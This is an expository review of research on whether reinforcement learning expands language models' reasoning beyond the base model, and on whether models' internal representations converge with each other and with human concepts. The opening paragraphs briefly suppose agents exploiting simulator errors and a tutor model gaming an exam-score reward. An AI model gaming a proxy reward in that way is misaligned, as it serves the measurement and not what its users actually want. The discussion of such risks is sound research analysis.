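One difficulty is the amount of practice needed. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, whereas a laboratory that ran one experiment an hour would need more than 550 years to run that many. A simulator would be faster, but it contains only the physics or biology its designers put into it, so an agent could learn to exploit its errors. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents learn their own models of the world and keep correcting them from observation, but the agents would still need enough observations to do this.

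The reward is also harder to specify. Winning is the whole aim of Go, but an exam score is only a proxy for knowing Spanish, and a tutor trained to raise scores might teach exam technique instead. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust which measurements the agent pursues. That could correct some mistakes, though it makes the agent depend again on what people notice and value.

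## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond human text

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, so whatever it learned came from its own games. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning only after training on a large part of what people have written. If it then gets better at mathematics, it may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, which researchers call expansion. Or it may now reliably solve problems that it previously solved only occasionally, which researchers call sharpening because training concentrates the model's probability on answers it could already produce.

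Both terms compare the trained model with its base model, not with human text. A base model may occasionally solve a problem that nobody has written about, so sharpening could still make a model more useful for finding new results. But if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, pre-training on human text sets the limit on what the model can find.

### How rewards change a model

In the standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one. The advantage of an attempt is

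(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58.

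If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a blind spot, because the problems a model cannot yet solve are the ones that could extend its abilities. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has a chance below 0.1%. Go programs that learn by playing themselves avoid this difficulty because every game has a winner, however badly both sides play.

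Rewards may still add an ability. The model uses the same weights for many problems, so practice on easier ones may raise its success rate on a harder one until it begins to earn rewards there too.

### Pass@k as evidence

Researchers try to separate sharpening from expansion with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, in 64 attempts and over 99% in 256. If training raises the success rate to 50%, users will notice a large improvement, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

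Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but B only once in 10,000 attempts. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%, because it now rarely solves B even in 256 attempts.

A language model gives every string some probability, so "solvable" here has to mean solvable within a stated number of attempts.

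### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

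On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did raise pass@k at every number of attempts, which shows that the test can detect an expansion.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions. These probabilities were as high as those of the base model's own most likely solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model, but this part of the evidence is limited because it comes from only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model to each problem.

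If training only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to one solution that has a 40% probability overall, and another leads to three solutions that have 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 and 0.36, which favours the second opening. Squaring the probabilities of the whole solutions gives 0.16 for the first opening and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, which favours the first.

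A computer cannot list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's program approximates this distribution. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. The program never checks whether an answer is correct and needs no training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

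On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. After training with GRPO, it scored 78.5%. Power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from training, and a low temperature alone achieved about two thirds. On a programming test, which differed from the mathematics used in training, power sampling did slightly better than the trained model (57.3% versus 53.7%).

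Power sampling did not work as well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested another base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 10.0% on the 2024 AIME with standard sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after GRPO. Even on MATH500, power sampling achieved only 18% of the gain from training. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because standard sampling in this study already used a fairly low temperature. Power sampling also left more of the long AIME answers unfinished. The results show that this form of sharpening cannot always replace training, though a better sampler might do more.

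Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the simplest evidence for sharpening in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They found 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards when it always chose its most likely token. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved 23.5% of the problems with one attempt on average, 78% with eight and all 29 with 64.

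The base model already solved these problems in almost a quarter of its attempts, so they were not far beyond its ability. Even for problems like these, a sample of 29 is too small to rule out that the base model would fail all 64 attempts on up to about 10% of them.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain came from formatting. Short training raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format. When they trained the model for 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Longer training thus also improved the model's reasoning, though this does not establish whether the model became able to solve any problems it could not solve before.

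### The case for expansion

ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, was an early paper claiming that enough training can expand what a model can do. According to Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ProRL improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models did poorly on. They suggest that it succeeded because pre-training had barely covered such tasks, whereas Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pre-training covers well.

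To test this explanation, they generated all the training data themselves. Their word problems require a chain of arithmetic operations, for example to work out how many animals live in a zoo. They pre-trained models with 100 million weights on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. When evaluating the models, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

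On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On problems with more than 10 operations, it also raised pass@128, by up to 42%, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, a length the base model could occasionally solve. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and which this training did not include. This is better evidence that training expanded the model's abilities than a gain on the practised problems, because the model could not simply have learned to repeat its own earlier successes.

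Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning produces real gains only when pre-training leaves room for improvement and the rewarded problems are at the edge of the model's competence, where it fails often but not always. Training on problems that were too easy only made existing skills more reliable, while problems that were too hard gave the model too little to learn from.

The base model also needed some experience of a problem's setting. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of pre-training data made up of two-operation problems in a different setting, such as teachers in a school. When the share was 0.1% or less, reward training failed to extend the model's skills to longer problems in that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

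These models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on arithmetic. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, with a billion weights, and trained it on ordinary text with a large share of mathematics. They saved copies of the model during pre-training and applied reinforcement learning to each. For the copy saved after only 4 billion of the 50 billion tokens, this raised pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially.

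When the researchers trained the model on written solutions first, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that this earlier training causes sharpening, because the model has already learned good solutions to the same questions and so explores less.

That explanation does not fit all the evidence, because Yue and colleagues also found sharpening when they applied rewards directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. This may be because the Qwen models they mainly used had already learned from material similar to worked solutions before their release. The two groups' results may also differ because Bansal and colleagues measured only up to 32 attempts, while the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@32 of only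 48% on that problem, so making rare successes more common can raise pass@32 without any expansion.

The results also depended on chance and on the task. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some training runs failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs. Direct reward training was less effective on competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pre-training increased the gain from rewards much more than making the model four times as large did.

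### The choices that training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for where in an answer the trained model's choices matter. They ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B side by side on 120 AIME problems, sampling each token from the base model unless the two models' first choices differed, in which case they used the trained model's token. The first choices differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's tokens there raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone.

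The borrowed tokens were a small proportion of the combined answers, but these answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 choices from the trained model. Each choice could affect everything the base model wrote afterwards.

About a third of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The later tokens were harder to imitate. When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagreed, the score reached only 14.7%. The trained model often writes "Wait", but making the base model write it at fixed kinds of places, as if to check its work, lowered the score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Where the model pauses or changes direction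 seems to matter more than whether it uses words associated with careful reasoning.

The combination also solved more problems over many attempts:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

In the first two rows, the trained model's advantage disappears by 256 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' results. But the third row suggests that the trained model's token choices are more useful than its own pass@256 shows. The combination's advantage over the trained model is statistically significant, while its advantage over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues note that this does not prove that training created new lines of reasoning. The combination keeps much of the base model's variety, and each attempt takes more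 computation because both models run at every step.

### What the base model needs to know

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether rewards add abilities depends on how often the base model already produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step separately. If it can do both, rewards make its successes more common. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them correctly, rewards may teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

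Qu describes 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues as an example of learning to combine known steps. They taught models individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reward training then taught the models to combine functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

Qu's own experiment uses two operations on strings of five digits. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 41752 becomes 17524. The second adds 3 to the leading digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 41752 becomes 71752. Each test problem combines the two operations in a sequence of two to four steps. Qu trained small models on different examples, then gave each the same reward training. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

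| Examples before reward training | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

In the second row, the model performed each operation perfectly when tested separately but never solved a problem that combined them, so it received no rewards. After training on a hundred examples of combinations, the model sometimes succeeded, and rewards then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300 examples, the model was already good before reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining improvement was in pass@1, as one would expect from sharpening.

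Gemma-3-1B, another small model, appeared to be an exception. It could already do both operations but solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each, yet reward training raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found that before this training, the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 20,000 attempts. That was apparently enough for reward training to reinforce.

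This case suggests that the dispute is partly about how often a model must succeed before training to count as already having an ability. The Gemma model had succeeded a few times before training, so its ability was not entirely new. But someone who tested it then with 64 or even 256 attempts per problem would very probably have concluded that it could not do the task. After training, it succeeded almost half the time.

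Developers can also give a model its first correct solutions to problems it rarely or never solves. Cai and colleagues sampled models up to 256 times per problem to find such problems. In each round of training, the models studied a teacher's solutions to 20 of them and then practised with rewards. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. This suggests that very few outside examples may be needed to get started, but it is not evidence that rewards alone expand models' abilities, because the teacher's solutions came from outside.

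### Lucky guesses and leaked problems

Pass@k can also overstate what a base model can do. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Guessing may favour base models because their answers are more varied. In the AIME experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

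Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. Guessing does not explain most of these successes, though the AIME sample is very small. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program must pass a whole set of tests. Pass@k does not measure how a model words its reasoning, and that wording can become odd under reward training.

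Leakage is harder to rule out. Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed copies of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the reward-training data, but the pre-training text of the Qwen models is not public. If a base model has memorised a published solution and reproduces it once in 100 attempts, reward training may only make it recall the solution more often. That would look like sharpening, even if the same training could have taught the model to solve a problem it had never seen. Generated problems, such as those of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, avoid this risk but are less like the problems people care about.

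### New steps and new sequences

In the controlled experiments where reinforcement learning expanded what models could do, the models mainly learned new sequences of familiar steps. When Qu's models had never seen the second operation, rewards did not help them discover it. Models that had seen it only in 300 examples of combined problems improved, but those examples had already shown them how to use it.

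A new sequence of familiar steps can still be a large advance. Suppose a base model gets each of a solution's 20 steps right half the time, so it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it completes the solution in 36% of attempts. A researcher using pass@256 would count the problem as newly solvable, while one who looked only at the individual steps would find nothing new.

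Zhang, Neubig and Yue looked for new sequences by comparing the structure of their models' correct solutions in the rarer setting with solutions in the familiar one. For problems with up to 10 operations, the models mostly reused familiar structures. For longer problems, they produced more structures unlike the familiar ones, especially if pre-training had included enough examples of the rarer setting. In Boden's terms, this is combinational or exploratory creativity, since the rules of arithmetic stay the same.

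How much this limits a model depends on the subject. A formal proof consists entirely of steps that fixed rules allow, so the proof of an unsolved conjecture could be a new sequence of old steps. A theory may require a new concept or measurement, which rearranging old steps may not supply. The test problems in these studies all had known answers, so solving ones that the base model could not doesn't show that a model has gone beyond what people know. A program that checks formal proofs, like the one used to train AlphaProof, can also reward a proof that nobody has found.

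## Whether internal representations stay close to human ones

A model can give the same answers as a person and still represent the problem differently. So researchers also compare representations, which are the patterns of activity inside a model. A model's representations can resemble those of other models, those of people, or the structure of whatever they represent. Evidence of one kind of resemblance may not be evidence of the others. For example, two models could represent something in the same inaccurate way.

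### Addition by rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add this way with the numbers 0 to 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so no training example showed that 5 comes after 4 or that the numbers form a circle.

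At first the network memorised the training answers and failed on the other questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network was adding.

The network turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine. It then adds the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

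cos(*a* + *b*) = cos(*a*)cos(*b*) − sin(*a*)sin(*b*)

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 and 5 become 270° and 150°. The identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. This is the cosine of both 60° (2 o'clock) and 300° (10 o'clock), but a similar identity for the sine rules out 10 o'clock.

The network arranges the numbers differently on each of five circles. On each circle, it scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the correct answer scores 1. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on one circle but −0.99 on another. If all five circles counted equally, that wrong answer would total about 1.4 and the correct one 5.

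The first clue to this method was that the network's activity rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the later parts of the network relied on only five frequencies. A single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units in the main layer.

Regular activity could have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also changed the network's calculations. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the other components from its output cut its error, measured by cross-entropy, by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network adds by rotation.

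The training data contained only questions and answers, so no example showed the method the network learned. The method was familiar to people, who have long known the trigonometry and used clock faces. Memorising the answers would also have fit the examples, but training included a penalty on large weights, which favoured rotation. Without this or a similar restriction, the network never generalised. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work that found other training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task. The data therefore doesn't determine the method, as the model that predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law also showed.

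### Measuring similarity between representations

Taking a network apart in this way requires a lot of manual work even for one tiny model. For larger models, researchers usually measure how similar two representations are by presenting the same items to both systems and checking whether they treat the same pairs of items as similar. They use this method because a unit in one network has no obvious counterpart in another network or in a person. People can take part by rating how similar two pictures or words are.

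Suppose two systems each represent four animals by a single number:

| Animal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | −6 | −4 |
| Sparrow | −4 | −6 |
| Salmon | 4 | 6 |
| Trout | 6 | 4 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of items in each system, then correlates the two sets of distances, often by rank. The robin and the trout are the farthest apart in system A, and the sparrow and the salmon in system B. The rank correlation is 0.45. It would be 1 if both systems put the distances in the same order.

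Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by shifting each system's numbers so that they average zero, as they already do here. It then makes a table, *K*, with an entry for every pair of items, equal to the product of their two numbers. If each item has several numbers, the entry is the sum of the products. With *L* as the same table for the other system,

CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖)

where ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of ⟨*K*, *K*⟩. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and overall changes of scale. For the four animals, ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is 9,216 and both ‖*K*‖ and ‖*L*‖ are 104, so CKA is 9,216/10,816, or 0.85.

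CKA is higher than RSA here because it gives the most weight to large differences, and both systems clearly separate birds from fish. The systems differ in the finer arrangement, such as which bird is closer to the fish. A third measure, neighbour overlap, is the share of each item's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems. With *k* = 1 the overlap is 1, since both systems place the birds next to each other and the fish next to each other. The same two systems can therefore look identical, very similar or only moderately similar, depending on the measure.

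RSA scores depend heavily on the choice of items. If half of the items are animals and half are vehicles, two systems that both separate these groups will score fairly high even if they agree on nothing else. Using ranks also discards the size of the differences between distances.

CKA scores can be high even for unrelated representations. For random numbers, the expected score is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is how many numbers represent each item. If both are 1,000, the score is about 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder, because wider models, which have a larger *d*, can look more similar for that reason alone. They also describe a depth confounder, which arises because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best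 match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, so the highest score may be high by chance.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about similarity between models. It proposes that neural networks with different training data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world.

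Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they counted how many of the image's ten nearest neighbours among the images matched the caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak similarity.

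"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

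PMI(*a*, *b*) = log[*P*(*a*, *b*)/(*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

A contrastive model learns to distinguish things that occur close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the best such model represents two things with a similarity equal to their pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than chance predicts, so if orange and yellow appear together four times as often, their PMI is log 4. If every event has exactly one image and one description, and each identifies the event, the probabilities of things occurring together are the same for images and text, so models of either kind should learn the same similarities. The researchers derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in images and another from language models. Both roughly resembled the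 arrangement that people perceive.

Real captions don't meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and one image can have many good captions. Some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot have identical representations if their data contains different information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made the representations more similar.

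### What the later tests found

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models while correcting for width and depth. They shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, then recalculated the score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. If τ is a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

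(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if the original score *s* is below τ. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

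Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that among only 1,024 images, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph might be another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption might describe the same make of car in any pose. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they instead set *k*, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the collection.

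*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of this fall comes from the measure. If *k* stays at ten while the collection grows, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to each item, so the test requires agreement about smaller differences. This is true, but when Koepke and colleagues compared language models with each other and vision models with each other in the same larger collections, the overlaps stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Two models trained on the same kind of data therefore agree about small differences much more than a vision model and a language model do.

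Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using ImageNet photographs and detailed captions, with the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of this ceiling by centered kernel alignment (CKA) but only 51% to 58% by representational similarity analysis (RSA), as one would expect if the two kinds of model share mainly broad distinctions. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions is probably not the only reason agreement fell short of the ceiling.

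The trend also weakened for newer language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, models that outscored the best one in the original study were no more similar to vision models than the earlier trend predicted, and their similarity appeared to level off. On tests more like text prediction, the trend partly continued. The researchers varied only the language models and kept to one family of vision models, so similarity might rise further if both kinds of model improved.

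It is unclear whether models are converging in the overall distances between items. Shi and colleagues found that correcting the highest score over all layers for chance can remove a real trend, because the chance level of that score rises with the number of dimensions a representation effectively uses. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected CKA still rose with model size. A different measure, used in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), compares spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. It seemed to show global agreement but adds little to neighbour overlap, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared in these trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

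### From agreement between models to the world

Huh and colleagues distinguish the claim that good models agree from the claim that they agree because they represent reality. Shared mistakes or shared designs would also produce agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found a CKA similarity score of 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for untrained ones with random weights. This can happen because transformers process input in similar ways before they have learned anything. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that CKA scores grouped recurrent networks by architecture.

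*Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. The result for untrained models shows that a high CKA is not evidence of learned agreement, but it does not show why trained models agree. Some of their agreement could still come from the world that the shared data describes.

The training data makes it hard to tell whether representations shared by different models reflect the world in general or human habits in particular. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and vision models learn from pictures that people chose to take and publish. If both kinds of model treat wedding cakes and bouquets as similar, the reason may be that people photograph and write about them together. The philosophical critique *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may share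 a statistical model of the processes behind their data, but denies that this shows they represent a single underlying reality. It suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

To test directly whether a representation matches the world, we need to know the world's structure independently. We know the structure of modular addition exactly, and the network's circular representations match it. A representation can also match the world without matching human ones. The concepts researchers extracted from AlphaZero helped it choose good moves, but grandmasters initially solved few of the puzzles based on them.

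### Comparing models with human concepts

Language models agree with people fairly well about broad categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychology experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture or birds. The researchers clustered the models' representations of the words and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layers. A high score did not require a large model, since BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older and simpler methods of representing words, also did about as well as recent language models.

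The models agreed less with people about which members of a category are typical. People consider an orange a typical fruit and a squash a less typical one. For most models, the rank correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. These correlations used the models' input embeddings, which represent each word before the model has processed any context, so deeper layers might match people better.

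Shani and colleagues also measured how efficiently each set of categories summarises the items. They added two quantities, the information needed to identify an item's group and the spread of items within groups. A lower total means a more efficient summary. Placing eight items in two equal groups, for example, requires one bit of information, while a single group requires none but has a large spread. The models' groupings had a lower total than the human ones, which Shani and colleagues interpret as a sign that models compress meanings more aggressively while people keep finer distinctions. Part of the models' advantage comes from the method, because the clustering program forms groups by minimising this kind of spread, and people did not form categories such as "furniture" that way.

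Other studies find a closer match. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from descriptions. The models' internal representations during this task predicted people's judgements well and corresponded closely to activity in the human brain. The task may partly explain the difference from the typicality result, since a model inferring a concept from a description can use more of its knowledge than a single word's embedding contains.

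How closely models match people also depends on the kind of concept. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 4,442 words. Both models agreed strongly with people on aspects such as emotion but less on those that involve the senses or movement. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, which the researchers linked to its additional training on images. This suggests that some differences from people come from gaps in the training data, which other kinds of data could fill.

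Two systems can also judge the same things to be similar for different reasons. Someone might group an orange with a lemon because both are fruit, while a vision model might do so because both are round and brightly coloured. The difference would show only with other items, such as a basketball, which looks like an orange but isn't food. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) looked for the separate dimensions behind such judgements. People relied mainly on dimensions related to meaning, and vision networks on visual ones. Many of the networks' dimensions looked like human ones but, on closer comparison, only approximated them, which a single similarity score would not reveal.

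### Vision models and the brain

More accurate models may not be more like people. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the size and architecture of vision models had essentially no effect on how well they matched human similarity judgements, while the training data and training task had much more effect. Larger vision models may therefore become more like each other without becoming more like people.

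For years, vision models that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain activity better, but this relationship has reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined how well these models predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. Researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the neurons' responses to some images from the model's internal activity, then test it on other images. The best predictions explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' activity and came from models with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, above which the predictions got worse.

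Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in hundreds of models from a public library, using recordings of neurons in monkeys as they looked at different parts of an image. Of the models, 111 recognised objects about as well as people, and four did better. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' activity only about as well as a small model from 2019.

In a third comparison, participants marked the parts of an image they considered important for recognising the object, and the researchers calculated which parts most influenced each model's decision. The best-matching model accounted for about half of the variation in what participants marked, and more accurate models matched less well. Some of these relied on backgrounds or even watermarks, which can identify an object in web images but don't help an animal recognise one.

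These three reversals are good evidence that higher accuracy does not by itself make a vision model more human-like. The cause is unclear, because newer models differ from older ones in several ways at once, and neither size, architecture nor the variety of training data explained the differences among the most accurate models. The divergence is not inevitable, since models predicted the responses of neurons better when the researchers trained them to recognise objects and also to rely on the regions that people had marked.

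### What post-training changes inside a model

The evidence so far suggests that a model's internal similarities can survive post-training even when its behaviour changes a lot. Koepke and colleagues found that post-training did not explain why recent language models had stopped becoming more similar to vision models, since base models alone showed the same levelling off. This evidence is indirect because they compared groups of models rather than each model with its own earlier version.

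In Laubrock's experiment with German texts, the models' internal states changed less than the way the models used them. But the experiment covered only one task, so other abilities may change differently.

Narrow training can change representations more. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and its representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' representations were. Huh and colleagues found that this similarity fell after CLIP was trained further to classify ImageNet photographs. That task only requires telling the categories apart, so a model can lose other information it learned from captions without doing worse on the task.

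Adjusting a model after training can also bring its representations closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues used one set of human similarity judgements to learn a linear transformation of vision models' representations, which is a fixed way of rescaling and combining their dimensions. This substantially improved the match with human judgements in two other datasets. The original models therefore already contained much of the information needed to match those judgements but gave it the wrong weight.

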